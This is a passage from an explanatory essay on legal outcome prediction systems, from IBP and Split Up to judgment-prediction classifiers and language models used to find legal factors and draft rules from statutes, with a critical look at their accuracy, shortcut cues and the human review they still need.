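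3. If the factors conflict, the program looks for past cases that contain all of them. If the same side won all of those cases, it wins the issue.
4. If the past cases conflict too, the program provisionally favours the side that won more of them and tries to explain the exceptions. An exception is explained if it contains an especially strong factor, absent from the new case, that accounts for its result. If an exception remains unexplained, the program makes no prediction on that issue.
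5. It combines its answers on the issues according to the model.

Step 4 is necessary partly because the collection records who won each case but not who won each issue. A defendant may have broken a confidence and still won because the information was worthless. That case should not count as evidence that there was no confidential relationship.

The invented trade-secret dispute shows how the model can resolve a tie between precedents. The new case has security measures (S), a confidentiality agreement (A), disclosure in negotiations (D) and a product that competitors could reverse engineer (R). Suppose S and A relate to secrecy, A and D to the confidential relationship, and R to value. S and A both favour the plaintiff, who therefore wins on secrecy. A and D conflict, but the only precedent with both is P1, which was decided for the plaintiff, so the model also favours the plaintiff on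 the confidential relationship. P2 tied with P1 when a program compared all four factors at once. The model does not use P2 to decide the confidential relationship, because P2 has no agreement and its reverse engineering relates to value.

R is the only factor that bears on the remaining issue, value. If R could decide that issue alone, the defendant would win the whole case, because the model does not allow a trade secret without value. To handle this kind of problem, IBP's builders marked some factors as too weak to decide an issue alone. If R is one of them, the plaintiff wins. An expert's opinion of reverse engineering again decides the dispute, as it did when SHYSTER's expert adjusted a weight. But a lawyer can read this opinion as a statement about one legal issue and argue with it, which is harder to do with a weight of 4.5.

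Brüninghaus and Ashley tested IBP on 186 trade-secret cases, predicting each one from the others. It was right about 91 per cent of the time. With that many cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 86 to 95 per cent, far narrower than any from the construction tests. IBP predicted better than either its model or the cases alone. It was also more accurate than standard programs that learn rules from examples or copy the outcomes of similar cases.

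This is the best evidence from the period that written legal knowledge can improve a forecast. The learning programs used the same factors, so the coding alone does not explain IBP's lead. The test was not fully independent, though, even with one case held back at a time, because the model's builders already knew this area of law and many of these cases from their work on CATO. The factors also came from judgments, in which judges tend to present the facts in a way that supports the result. IBP would probably do worse if a lawyer had to code a client's story before trial, because that is harder than coding a judgment.

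The result also does not show that IBP would keep its lead with a larger collection of cases. A learning program has to infer from only 186 examples that value and secrecy are separate requirements, while IBP has that distinction built in. With many thousands of cases, the learning program might learn it too.

### Split Up: experts for the structure, networks for the weights

In November 1991 Tony Graham, a judge of the Family Court of Australia, asked researchers at La Trobe University to model how the court divides property after a divorce. Zeleznikow and Stranieri, in *Using soft computing to model discretionary decision-making in the Split Up system*, recall that they were reluctant because they thought the Family Law Act left too much to the judge's discretion. The Act lists the relevant considerations but doesn't specify how to weigh or combine them. Different judges can and do reach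 different results on the same facts.

Their first version, in 1992, used only rules. It gave reasonably accurate answers, but they felt it did not capture the judge's discretion. They then split the work according to what experts could and could not tell them.

A judge first decides which assets the court can divide, and the team kept rules for this part. Their expert was Renata Alexander, who had spent more than twenty years with the Legal Aid Commission of Victoria. Turning transcripts of her interviews into rules was slow, so the team asked her to draw her conversation with an imaginary client as a diagram of questions and answers. In thirteen one-hour sessions she produced 51 diagrams containing 230 points. The diagrams evidently sped up the work a good deal, at least for questions she already knew how to settle.

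The judge then decides what percentage each spouse receives. For this decision, the experts identified the relevant factors and arranged them in a hierarchy, without saying how to weigh them. *Knowledge Discovery for Decision Support in Law* (Stranieri and Zeleznikow, 2000) reports 94 factors, grouped into 35 small arguments. Rules from the experts supply the conclusion in 15 of these arguments, and neural networks supply it in the other 20. The conclusion of one argument becomes an input to the next, until the last network predicts the percentage from each spouse's past contributions, each spouse's future needs and the couple's wealth.

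For example, the husband may have contributed much more than the wife, directly through money and indirectly in other ways, while both did about the same amount in the home. The conclusion of one argument is that his overall contributions were much greater. If the spouses' needs are similar and their wealth is average, the last argument predicts that he will receive 65 per cent.

This division of the task was meant to overcome a shortage of data. Stranieri and Zeleznikow say that, by the usual rules of thumb, a program would need many tens of thousands of cases to find useful patterns among 94 factors, but they had 103 cases. Many cases also lacked values for many factors. A childless couple, for example, has no values for factors about children. A small argument needs only a few factors, so the team could train that argument's network on the cases that had values for all of them.

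The last network illustrates the saving. Each of its three inputs has five levels, so there are 125 possible combinations. The network has 336 weights, connecting 15 input units, 12 hidden units and 13 outputs, one for each percentage it can predict. A single network that took all 94 factors as inputs, with the same hidden units and outputs, would have at least 1,284. Even 336 weights is a lot for 103 cases, but the experts' hierarchy removed most of the problem before training began.

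### How well did Split Up predict?

The team tested each network by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the cases into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They measured each error by how many places the answer was from the correct one, because missing by 5 percentage points is much less serious than missing by 20. The last network was more than one place out in 16 per cent of cases, more than two places out in 12 per cent and more than three places out in 3 per cent.

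Most of its predictions were therefore close, but the 3 per cent figure tells us little, because the team trained each network until errors of three or more places had fallen to that level. Their table also lists errors of more than three places for a network with only three possible answers, which is impossible. The scores measure each network separately, whereas in use a mistake low in the hierarchy can pass upwards and change the final percentage.

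The comparison with lawyers was much smaller, with eight lawyers predicting the outcomes of three cases. The builders considered the results favourable, but three cases are too few to show that Split Up is as good as a lawyer. Agreement with lawyers is also only indirect evidence of how well it predicts judges' decisions. Stranieri and Zeleznikow acknowledge that Split Up's conclusions were sometimes very different from the lawyers', which they usually attribute to the small training set.

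Judges with discretion sometimes treat similar couples differently, so the team did not regard every contradiction between cases as an error. They removed only the cases that their experts considered wrongly decided. This is more defensible than Mackaay and Robillard's screening, which discarded any case that disagreed with its neighbours. But it means that the network learned from outcomes the experts approved of, and a client may still come before a judge who would rule as the judges in the discarded cases did.

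Judges had decided the training cases in 1993, mostly in Melbourne. Users noticed that Split Up reflected Melbourne's judges more than those in the more conservative outlying states. Politicians were also calling for a presumption that both spouses had contributed equally. If Parliament had adopted it, the builders would have needed cases decided under the new law before they could retrain the networks on contributions, whereas they could have rewritten a rule the same day.

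Split Up's explanations followed Toulmin's scheme of claim, data, warrant and backing. Users first saw the data behind a conclusion. If they doubted an item that came from an earlier argument, they could ask for that argument's explanation. In the 2000 account, the team divided the warrant in two. One part explains why a fact is relevant, and its backing is a section of the Act or a precedent. The other explains why the conclusion follows from the facts, and its backing is that a network trained on 103 unreported cases produced that conclusion. The team was unusually honest in showing users that the percentage itself has only statistical support.

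According to Zeleznikow and Stranieri, judges, mediators and lawyers who tried the system were impressed by it, and most singled out the hierarchy of factors, which experts had written, as a source of knowledge about how to divide property systematically.

### Finding the factors in text

IBP and Split Up both needed people to read judgments and code them. Brüninghaus and Ashley, in *Toward Adding Knowledge to Learning Algorithms for Indexing Legal Cases*, thought that the effort of doing this by hand was limiting case-based systems. With their program SMILE, they tried to find CATO's factors automatically.

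SMILE treats each factor as a classification problem. People first read a set of case summaries and mark the sentences that show a factor is present. For the factor about confidentiality agreements, they might mark "Jones signed a promise not to reveal the recipe". The program learns what the marked sentences have in common and looks for similar ones in a new summary.

The researchers replaced the names of people and companies with their roles, such as "defendant", because a name like "Jones" doesn't help in a dispute between other people. They also used grammatical analysis to record who did what to whom, because "the plaintiff told the defendant" and "the defendant told the plaintiff" contain the same words but can favour opposite sides. Both steps helped SMILE assign factors, and IBP's results were best when it used the output of the grammatical version.

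Ashley and Brüninghaus (2009), in *Automatically classifying case texts and predicting outcomes*, combined the programs SMILE and IBP. SMILE reads a short description of the facts and lists the factors, and IBP uses the list to predict and explain the outcome. Santosh and colleagues point out that earlier programs that reasoned with factors had all depended on manual coding, and that SMILE+IBP automated that step without bypassing the legal reasoning.

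The automation reduced accuracy considerably. Ashley and Brüninghaus considered IBP's results quite strong and SMILE's much weaker, and claimed only some success for the combination. Even if a program judged each of CATO's 26 factors correctly 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it would get all 26 right in only about a quarter of cases. A single mistake can change the predicted winner, though many don't.

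A wrong factor also spoils IBP's explanation, whether SMILE or a human coder assigned it. A lawyer can catch the mistake fairly easily by comparing the list of factors with the description, which takes much less time than coding a whole collection. SMILE might therefore have been more useful for assisting human coders than for replacing them, even if its accuracy was too low for forecasting.

### What people still had to supply

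The combined systems changed which work experts did, and the amount they saved depended on the area of law.

| System | People supplied | The program took from cases | Who coded the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction predictors | The features to record | Similar cases or network weights | People |
| IBP | Factors, the model of issues and the strength of some factors | The likely winner of an issue with conflicting factors | People |
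| Split Up | The hierarchy, 15 sets of rules and the legal reasons in the explanations | The weighing of factors in 20 arguments | People |
| SMILE+IBP | Everything IBP needed, plus marked-up summaries | Everything IBP learned, plus the wording that indicates each factor | The program, from a written summary |

Split Up's experts listed the relevant factors and its networks learned the weights, so the experts did not have to supply weights themselves, which the experts on PROLEXS had been unable to do. This approach works only if the list of factors is reasonably complete. The Split Up team therefore left out decisions about children, because the Act told judges to put the child's welfare first and neither Parliament nor the courts had clearly defined what that included. A network could have learned weights for any list the team drew up, but judges could still have relied on factors that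 were not on it.

The method also needs many ordinary cases. Zeleznikow and Stranieri estimated that about 1,000 Australian divorces a year reached judgment, and thought that most other civil fields produced fewer than twenty judgments. IBP can manage with fewer cases because it relies more on its model, but that model is specific to trade secrets. *Issue-Based Prediction Basics* describes a later plan by Ashley and Matthias Grabmair to release IBP as open-source software. Anyone using it for another kind of dispute would still have to write a new model, choose new factors and code a new set of precedents.

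By 2000 Stranieri and Zeleznikow were trying to make their training set ten times larger. People would have to check each judgment for 94 factors, or nearly 97,000 values in total.

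## Have large case collections and language models removed the bottleneck?

A quarter of a century after the Split Up team set out to enlarge its training set, *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to answer a fixed list of questions about 835,190 documents from 102,721 American civil cases. Each document is described by 98 features, which makes about 82 million values, more than any team could have coded by hand. Some values come from the model's answers, and software calculated others from the text and from the outcomes of earlier cases.

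System builders in the 1990s had too few cases, had to code each one themselves, and could rarely give legal reasons for a prediction. Researchers have made a good deal of progress on the first two problems, but much of the new data is flawed because courts wrote it after deciding the cases.

### Learning from finished judgments

From about 2016, before language models could code cases, researchers trained classifiers directly on the words of published judgments, without coding them for a list of factors. Many used judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, which publishes its decisions online and finds either that a state violated the human rights convention or that it did not. The early programs counted words and short phrases. Later ones used BERT, a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language and needs only some further training on the cases.

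According to *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024), more than a hundred papers have claimed to predict court outcomes from the text of proceedings. One popular collection had about 11,000 cases, so data was no longer scarce. But the programs usually relied on the court's own written account of the facts. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that court staff draft this part of the judgment during the proceedings and finish it only after the judges have decided. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) makes the more basic objection that a judge has to establish the facts from conflicting evidence and usually does so only when giving judgment, so a litigant who wants a forecast has no established facts to put into the program.

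*Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, by Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, measured how much prediction accuracy depends on the choice of document. The human rights court sends some applications to the government concerned, often years before judgment, with a summary of the applicant's account and a list of questions. The team trained the same programs on these early documents and on the facts in the eventual judgments for the same cases. The table gives the accuracy of one BERT-based program, trained only on cases from years before the one it predicted.

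| Year of judgment | Using facts from the judgment | Using documents published before judgment | Predicting "violation" every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 84% | 68% | 60% |
| 2019 | 92% | 65% | 58% |
| 2020 | 56% | 62% | 67% |

The program was 16 percentage points less accurate with the early documents in 2018 and 27 points less accurate in 2019, though it still beat the constant guess by seven or eight points. In 2020, accuracy on the judgments fell sharply, and the team could not find out why. Predicting "violation" every time would have beaten all three of their programs that year, whichever documents they used.

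Hindsight probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The early documents give only the applicant's side, so they also leave out information that a well-prepared lawyer might have.

### Shallow cues

Some programs relied on clues that had nothing to do with the dispute. In the collection that Santosh, Xu and colleagues examined, about 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were inadmissible, meaning the court had rejected the application on formal grounds without examining its merits. The collection labelled these cases "no violation". Almost all of them began with a stock sentence about the applicant and the applicant's lawyer. Other judgments put that sentence in a separate section that came first, so the paragraphs that followed had higher numbers.

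A BERT-based program scored 81 out of 100 on this collection by the F1 measure, which balances missed cases against false alarms. When the researchers removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases, its score fell to 51. Adding the word "represented" to the facts of a case could also change the prediction from violation to non-violation. Like Bench-Capon's networks in 1993, these programs could score well without using the right conditions.

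The team then compared the paragraphs that influenced the program most with those an expert had marked as relevant. If the expert had marked five, the team took the program's top five and counted the matches. When the program predicted which articles a state had violated, 40 per cent matched, but a random choice would have matched 37 per cent. An expert on the court then picked out misleading words, and the researchers trained the program to ignore them, along with the length of the text and the identity of the state. That raised the share that matched to 46 per cent.

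A low match is a little hard to interpret because experts may disagree about which words matter, as Santosh and colleagues note in their 2024 survey of the field. They also mention a pilot study in which highlighting the passages a model relied on did not help people predict outcomes.

A British study is more encouraging. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) collected 33,158 employment tribunal claims over matters such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. Their best program counted three-word phrases in short summaries of the facts and scored 62 on the F1 measure. Law PhD students specialising in employment law scored about 51 using the same summaries.

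The researchers suspected that the summaries contained phrases that gave away the outcome, such as "claimant failed to". They had a language model check the program's 5,000 phrases, and it flagged 200. The original program scored 62.3. A program that used only the flagged phrases scored 56, so they were almost enough to predict the outcome. But a program trained without them scored 61.6, hardly less than the original.

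This is good news if the list of giveaways is right, which is doubtful. A law professor who reviewed a sample of 30 phrases agreed with the model's sorting of only 53 per cent of them. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the ordinary name for a wage claim, which the claimant would know before the hearing. The model may also have missed subtler hints.

### What a hundred thousand cases add

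Lera and colleagues avoided the problem by using only documents filed before the outcome. They trained their program on earlier cases and tested it on later ones. Each time someone filed a document, the program forecast whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. It was right for 61 per cent of documents, compared with 45 per cent for predicting a settlement every time.

That average includes a small group of easy cases. When the program gave a win or a loss a probability above 90 per cent, it was right at least 95 per cent of the time, but it gave a probability that high for only about one document in twenty.

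The strongest predictor was how often plaintiffs had won the most similar earlier cases, which is close to what Mackaay and Robillard used in 1974. Information about judges and law firms added little to the program's other information. This counts somewhat against Hunter's advice to record the judge's name, although the outcomes of similar cases may already reflect a judge's habits.

A version with only basic information, such as the area of law, the types of party and the rulings so far, was right for 58 per cent of documents. Adding the text, similar cases and the records of judges and firms raised that by only three points, and did not help in the most uncertain cases. Lera and colleagues can't say whether the law was unsettled in those cases or the parties knew things that were not on the record.

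Large collections also leave gaps for programs that argue from precedent, like HYPO and CATO. *AI & Law models of case-based reasoning and their applications* (Prakken, 2025) describes a student's project for the Dutch office that decides whether people are fit to drive. The office had ruled out machine learning as opaque, so the student used about 12,700 past decisions as precedents. The program followed a precedent if the new case was at least as strong for the precedent's result on every dimension. It needed a fallback when no precedent decided the case or when precedents conflicted.

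| Fallback when the precedents did not settle the case | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer "fit" | 70% |
| Answer "unfit" | 64% |
| Copy the most similar case | 91% |

These figures imply that the precedents failed to settle between 48 and 66 per cent of cases, even though there were more than eighty times as many precedents as CATO had. In each unsettled case, one of the first two fallbacks is right and the other is wrong. Their error rates, 30 and 36 per cent, add up to 66 per cent, which counts each unsettled case once and each wrongly settled case twice. The third row shows that at most 9 per cent of cases were wrongly settled, so at least 48 per cent were unsettled. Copying the most similar case every time, without any legal structure, scored 92 per cent.

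### Is 80 per cent good enough?

In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues at University College London built a text classifier that matched the European Court of Human Rights' decisions in almost four out of five cases, and newspapers wrote about an AI judge. Medvedeva and colleagues point out that the score was too high because the input still included some of the court's own arguments about the outcome.

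Bench-Capon, in *Legal Cases*, objects that even a genuine 80 per cent accuracy would be unacceptable for deciding cases, because a fifth of the parties would get the wrong result. He also thinks a percentage is the wrong way to judge a court, because a judge who makes a new rule is not trying to match an existing answer. The rule succeeds if other lawyers come to accept it and it survives appeal, which requires a convincing argument.

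His other reasons concern the data. A learning program learns from past decisions, some of them prejudiced or out of date, while a court makes rules for future cases. It also needs many ordinary decisions, though courts can build a rule on a few landmark ones. He would therefore keep expert-built models, whose reasons people can read and dispute.

Bench-Capon adds that learning programs seem unable to do much better than 80 per cent, while the reported scores of expert-built ones are generally above 90. This is the weakest part of his case. IBP also relied on hindsight to score 91 per cent, and the BERT-based program scored just as well on the judgments of 2019 when it had hindsight too. A fair comparison would give both kinds of program only what was known before trial.

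He is right about deciding cases, but the people who built the classifiers mostly had other uses in mind. In Legal Futures' *The robot judge*, Aletras says he does not expect AI to replace judges or lawyers. He suggests using it to find patterns and pick out likely violations, which the court could then hear first. A program that is wrong a fifth of the time might do that job adequately if every applicant still gets a hearing, though some deserving people would wait longer. An insurer setting aside money for thousands of claims can tolerate individual mistakes even more easily.

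### Can a language model choose the factors?

Santosh and colleagues claim in their survey that language models help relieve the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck for people who build models of the law. They leave open whether a language model can turn a large body of law into a correct representation. The knowledge engineer's work included choosing factors, finding them in cases and writing rules, and the evidence differs for each task.

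Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, tried the first task on American drug trafficking cases in which the court had to decide whether the police had reasonable suspicion to detain a motorist. They gave language models the relevant parts of 50 opinions, ten at a time, and had them propose factors. Someone unfamiliar with this area of law read three cases and some guidelines, then merged and tidied the proposals. The researchers also tried using language models for the tidying.

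To compare the lists, the researchers had language models mark which factors were present in each case, then trained a standard classifier to predict the court's conclusion from the marks. A score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than chance.

| List of factors | Cases marked by an expert | Cases marked by Llama 3 | Cases marked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
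| Proposed by a model, tidied by a person | not tested | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Proposed and tidied by a model | not tested | 0.24 | 0.36 |

When Llama 3 was used for the marking, the list tidied by a person did as well as the experts' list. With a second kind of classifier, the experts' list did better, scoring 0.61 against 0.46 for the tidied list. Both results are tentative because the test set had only about 35 cases. Both language models date from 2024.

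The legal mistakes are more informative than the scores. Every list that began with a model's proposals included the officer's training and experience as a factor, and the person who edited one of the lists left it in. Judges mention it often, but it affects whether to believe the officer and is no reason to suspect the driver. Anyone who knew this area of law would have deleted it. But Llama also proposed a factor about disguise, such as wrapping packages in Christmas paper. The researchers traced it to a real opinion and found that it could be a reasonable addition to the experts' list.

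### Finding known factors in a text

SMILE had trouble finding CATO's factors in case summaries. In October 2026, Zhang and Ashley reported in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* that language models represent all 26 factors internally. To process a passage, a language model converts it into long lists of numbers. Zhang and Ashley trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from those numbers whether the passage contained a given factor. They used three small open models, two from the Qwen3 family and Gemma 2.

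Each probe's score was the chance that it would rank a passage with the factor above one without it. Guessing would score 0.5. The best probes scored at least 0.998 for every factor in all three models.

The researchers also used software that splits the numbers into tens of thousands of features. For each factor, a single well-chosen feature was enough to detect it with a score between 0.86 and 1.00. In the smallest model, the same feature worked best for two factors that CATO treats as separate: that someone could reverse engineer the product, and that the defendant actually did so. A program that confused the two would misdescribe the invented trade-secret dispute, in which reverse engineering was only a possibility.

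These results come from easy material. One language model wrote nearly 7,900 passages of a few sentences each, a second labelled them and a third settled disagreements. A classifier that only counted words and pairs of words also achieved near-perfect scores, so the wording alone was enough to identify the factors. Real opinions are longer, mix several factors and include facts that the parties dispute. Zhang and Ashley name full opinions as the next test. Their probes also show that the information is present in a model, but not whether the model uses it to answer a legal question.

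### Drafting rules from statutes

The third task is translating a statute into code, as Fariba Sadri did for the British Nationality Act. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes language models translating parts of the US tax code into Prolog. The models quickly produced usable code that the researchers could refine, but it had many errors and depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

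In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), the model's draft translations of traffic rules captured many exceptions introduced by "unless". But when a rule relied on a vague concept, the model could not supply a number for it without outside information. It also tended to turn "Stop until the light turns green" into a permanent ban, and did not consistently record which of two conflicting rules took priority, as when an emergency rule overrides an ordinary one. A missing priority would be harder to notice than the permanent ban, because it could stay hidden until a case involved both rules.

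Researchers have tried several ways of catching such errors. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) evaluates the drafts on six questions, including whether they cover the whole provision and whether each rule correctly expresses a duty or a permission. The same request could produce different rules on different runs, even with settings meant to prevent this, so approving one draft does not show that the method is reliable.

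*On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (2025) automates most of the checking. One language-model agent proposes the legal concepts, another drafts the rules, and a third combines them. The system then keeps revising until it gets every training example right. That should catch many mistakes, but rules can fit every example and still omit a condition, as with Bench-Capon's invented hospital benefit.

Other projects keep people in charge. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), a model drafts if-then rules from the European Union's data protection regulation, along with code in PROLEG, a language for legal rules. Legal experts check the rules and PROLEG specialists check the code. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) describes an earlier project in which GPT-4o wrote and revised Prolog rules while a knowledge engineer kept control of the legal interpretation.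 Experts and engineers still work together in both projects, but they now spend their time reviewing drafts.

There are also ways to save labour without a language model. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), government-backed programmes in New Zealand, France and Germany use visual tools that let legislative drafters encode requirements as decision trees without writing code, which is close to what Morris proposed.

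### Passing the facts to a hand-built model

A language model can also be used to read the case, with rules written by people then applied to reach the conclusion. SMILE and IBP were combined in this way in 2009. The survey by Santosh and colleagues lists several such hybrids from the 2020s. In one, SCALE, software finds factors in disputes over internet domain names, such as whether the owner had genuinely used the name in business before hearing of the complaint. A logical model then predicts the result. Its builders annotated about 16,000 decisions, using software to project annotations onto new texts. Others have done similar work on human rights cases.

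Newer projects use language models to extract the facts. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) cites a 2025 study of Chinese private lending disputes in which GPT-4 extracted the facts and a neural network accurately predicted the judgments. This removes the need to code the facts by hand but still provides no legal reasons, because the neural network is also a learned predictor. In October 2025, Prakken described using language models to supply the inputs of hand-built models as "initial work". *Machina Pauliana* (2026) applied a combination of neural and rule-based methods to Dutch insolvency law.

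JusticeBot, a tool for landlord and tenant disputes in Quebec that thousands of people have used, relies on human coding instead. Legal experts read past cases, work out the steps judges follow and encode them as questions for the user (Westermann and Benyekhlef 2023, *JusticeBot*). When a question contains a vague term, the program shows how judges have applied it. For example, one judge found that a tenant who paid late seven times in 12 months was "frequently late", while in another case two late payments in three months were not enough. The user then decides which case is closer to their own. The tool does not predict who will win, but a coding mistake may still mislead users about their rights.

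### Reasons on demand

Unlike the 1990s networks, language models can give reasons, and they can write a legal argument for almost any result. It is harder to tell whether those arguments are good. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tests their quality on 30 freedom of expression cases. Models receive the facts, write an assessment and reach a decision. The researchers then compare the assessment with the court's reasoning on matters such as whether the restriction was lawful and proportionate.

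They chose a small set of recent cases because the models had memorised well-known ones in early experiments. Watson and colleagues have the same worry about forecasts, since a language model may have been trained on the text of the judgment it is supposed to predict, or on an article about it. No network of the 1990s could have been trained on such text.

A program may give an excellent argument for an answer it reached in some other way, as with Split Up's explanations. Prakken describes a method that at least ties the argument to real cases. It treats the training cases as precedents and looks for one that would force the predicted result. If there is none, it cites a similar case and tries to argue that the differences don't matter. A lawyer can look up the case and judge the comparison, but still can't see how the predictor reached its result.

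### Who checks the output, and at what cost?

Santosh and colleagues' claim is best supported for coding cases. In the employment study, a language model labelled 32,030 claims for training, and an expert labelled only the 1,128 used for testing. Zhang and Ashley had a person check 220 of their passages, and agreement on 217 suggests a true agreement rate between about 96 and 99.7 per cent. Checking a sample is enough for forecasting, because a forecast built on thousands of cases can still be useful if some labels are wrong. A sample check would not help a client whose own case the model had coded wrongly.

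Language models help less with the unstated expertise that Feigenbaum wanted knowledge engineers to draw out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes that most explicit knowledge is in written texts, and until recently no program could extract it on a large scale. A model can now read every reported tenancy case, but not the expertise that tenancy lawyers have never put into words. At best it might infer the missing weights from the outcomes, as the PROLEXS network did.

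Rules need the most checking. A wrong rule affects everyone it applies to, so a reviewer cannot approve the rules for a whole statute after checking only a sample. Somebody has to compare each rule with the statute's text and look for exceptions that the draft leaves out. This is probably quicker than writing the rules from scratch, but it needs the same people whose time Susskind found hard to get in 1990.

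The reviewers may also disagree. In the employment study, the law professor and a doctoral student independently judged whether each of the 30 sampled phrases gave away the result. They disagreed on about eight.
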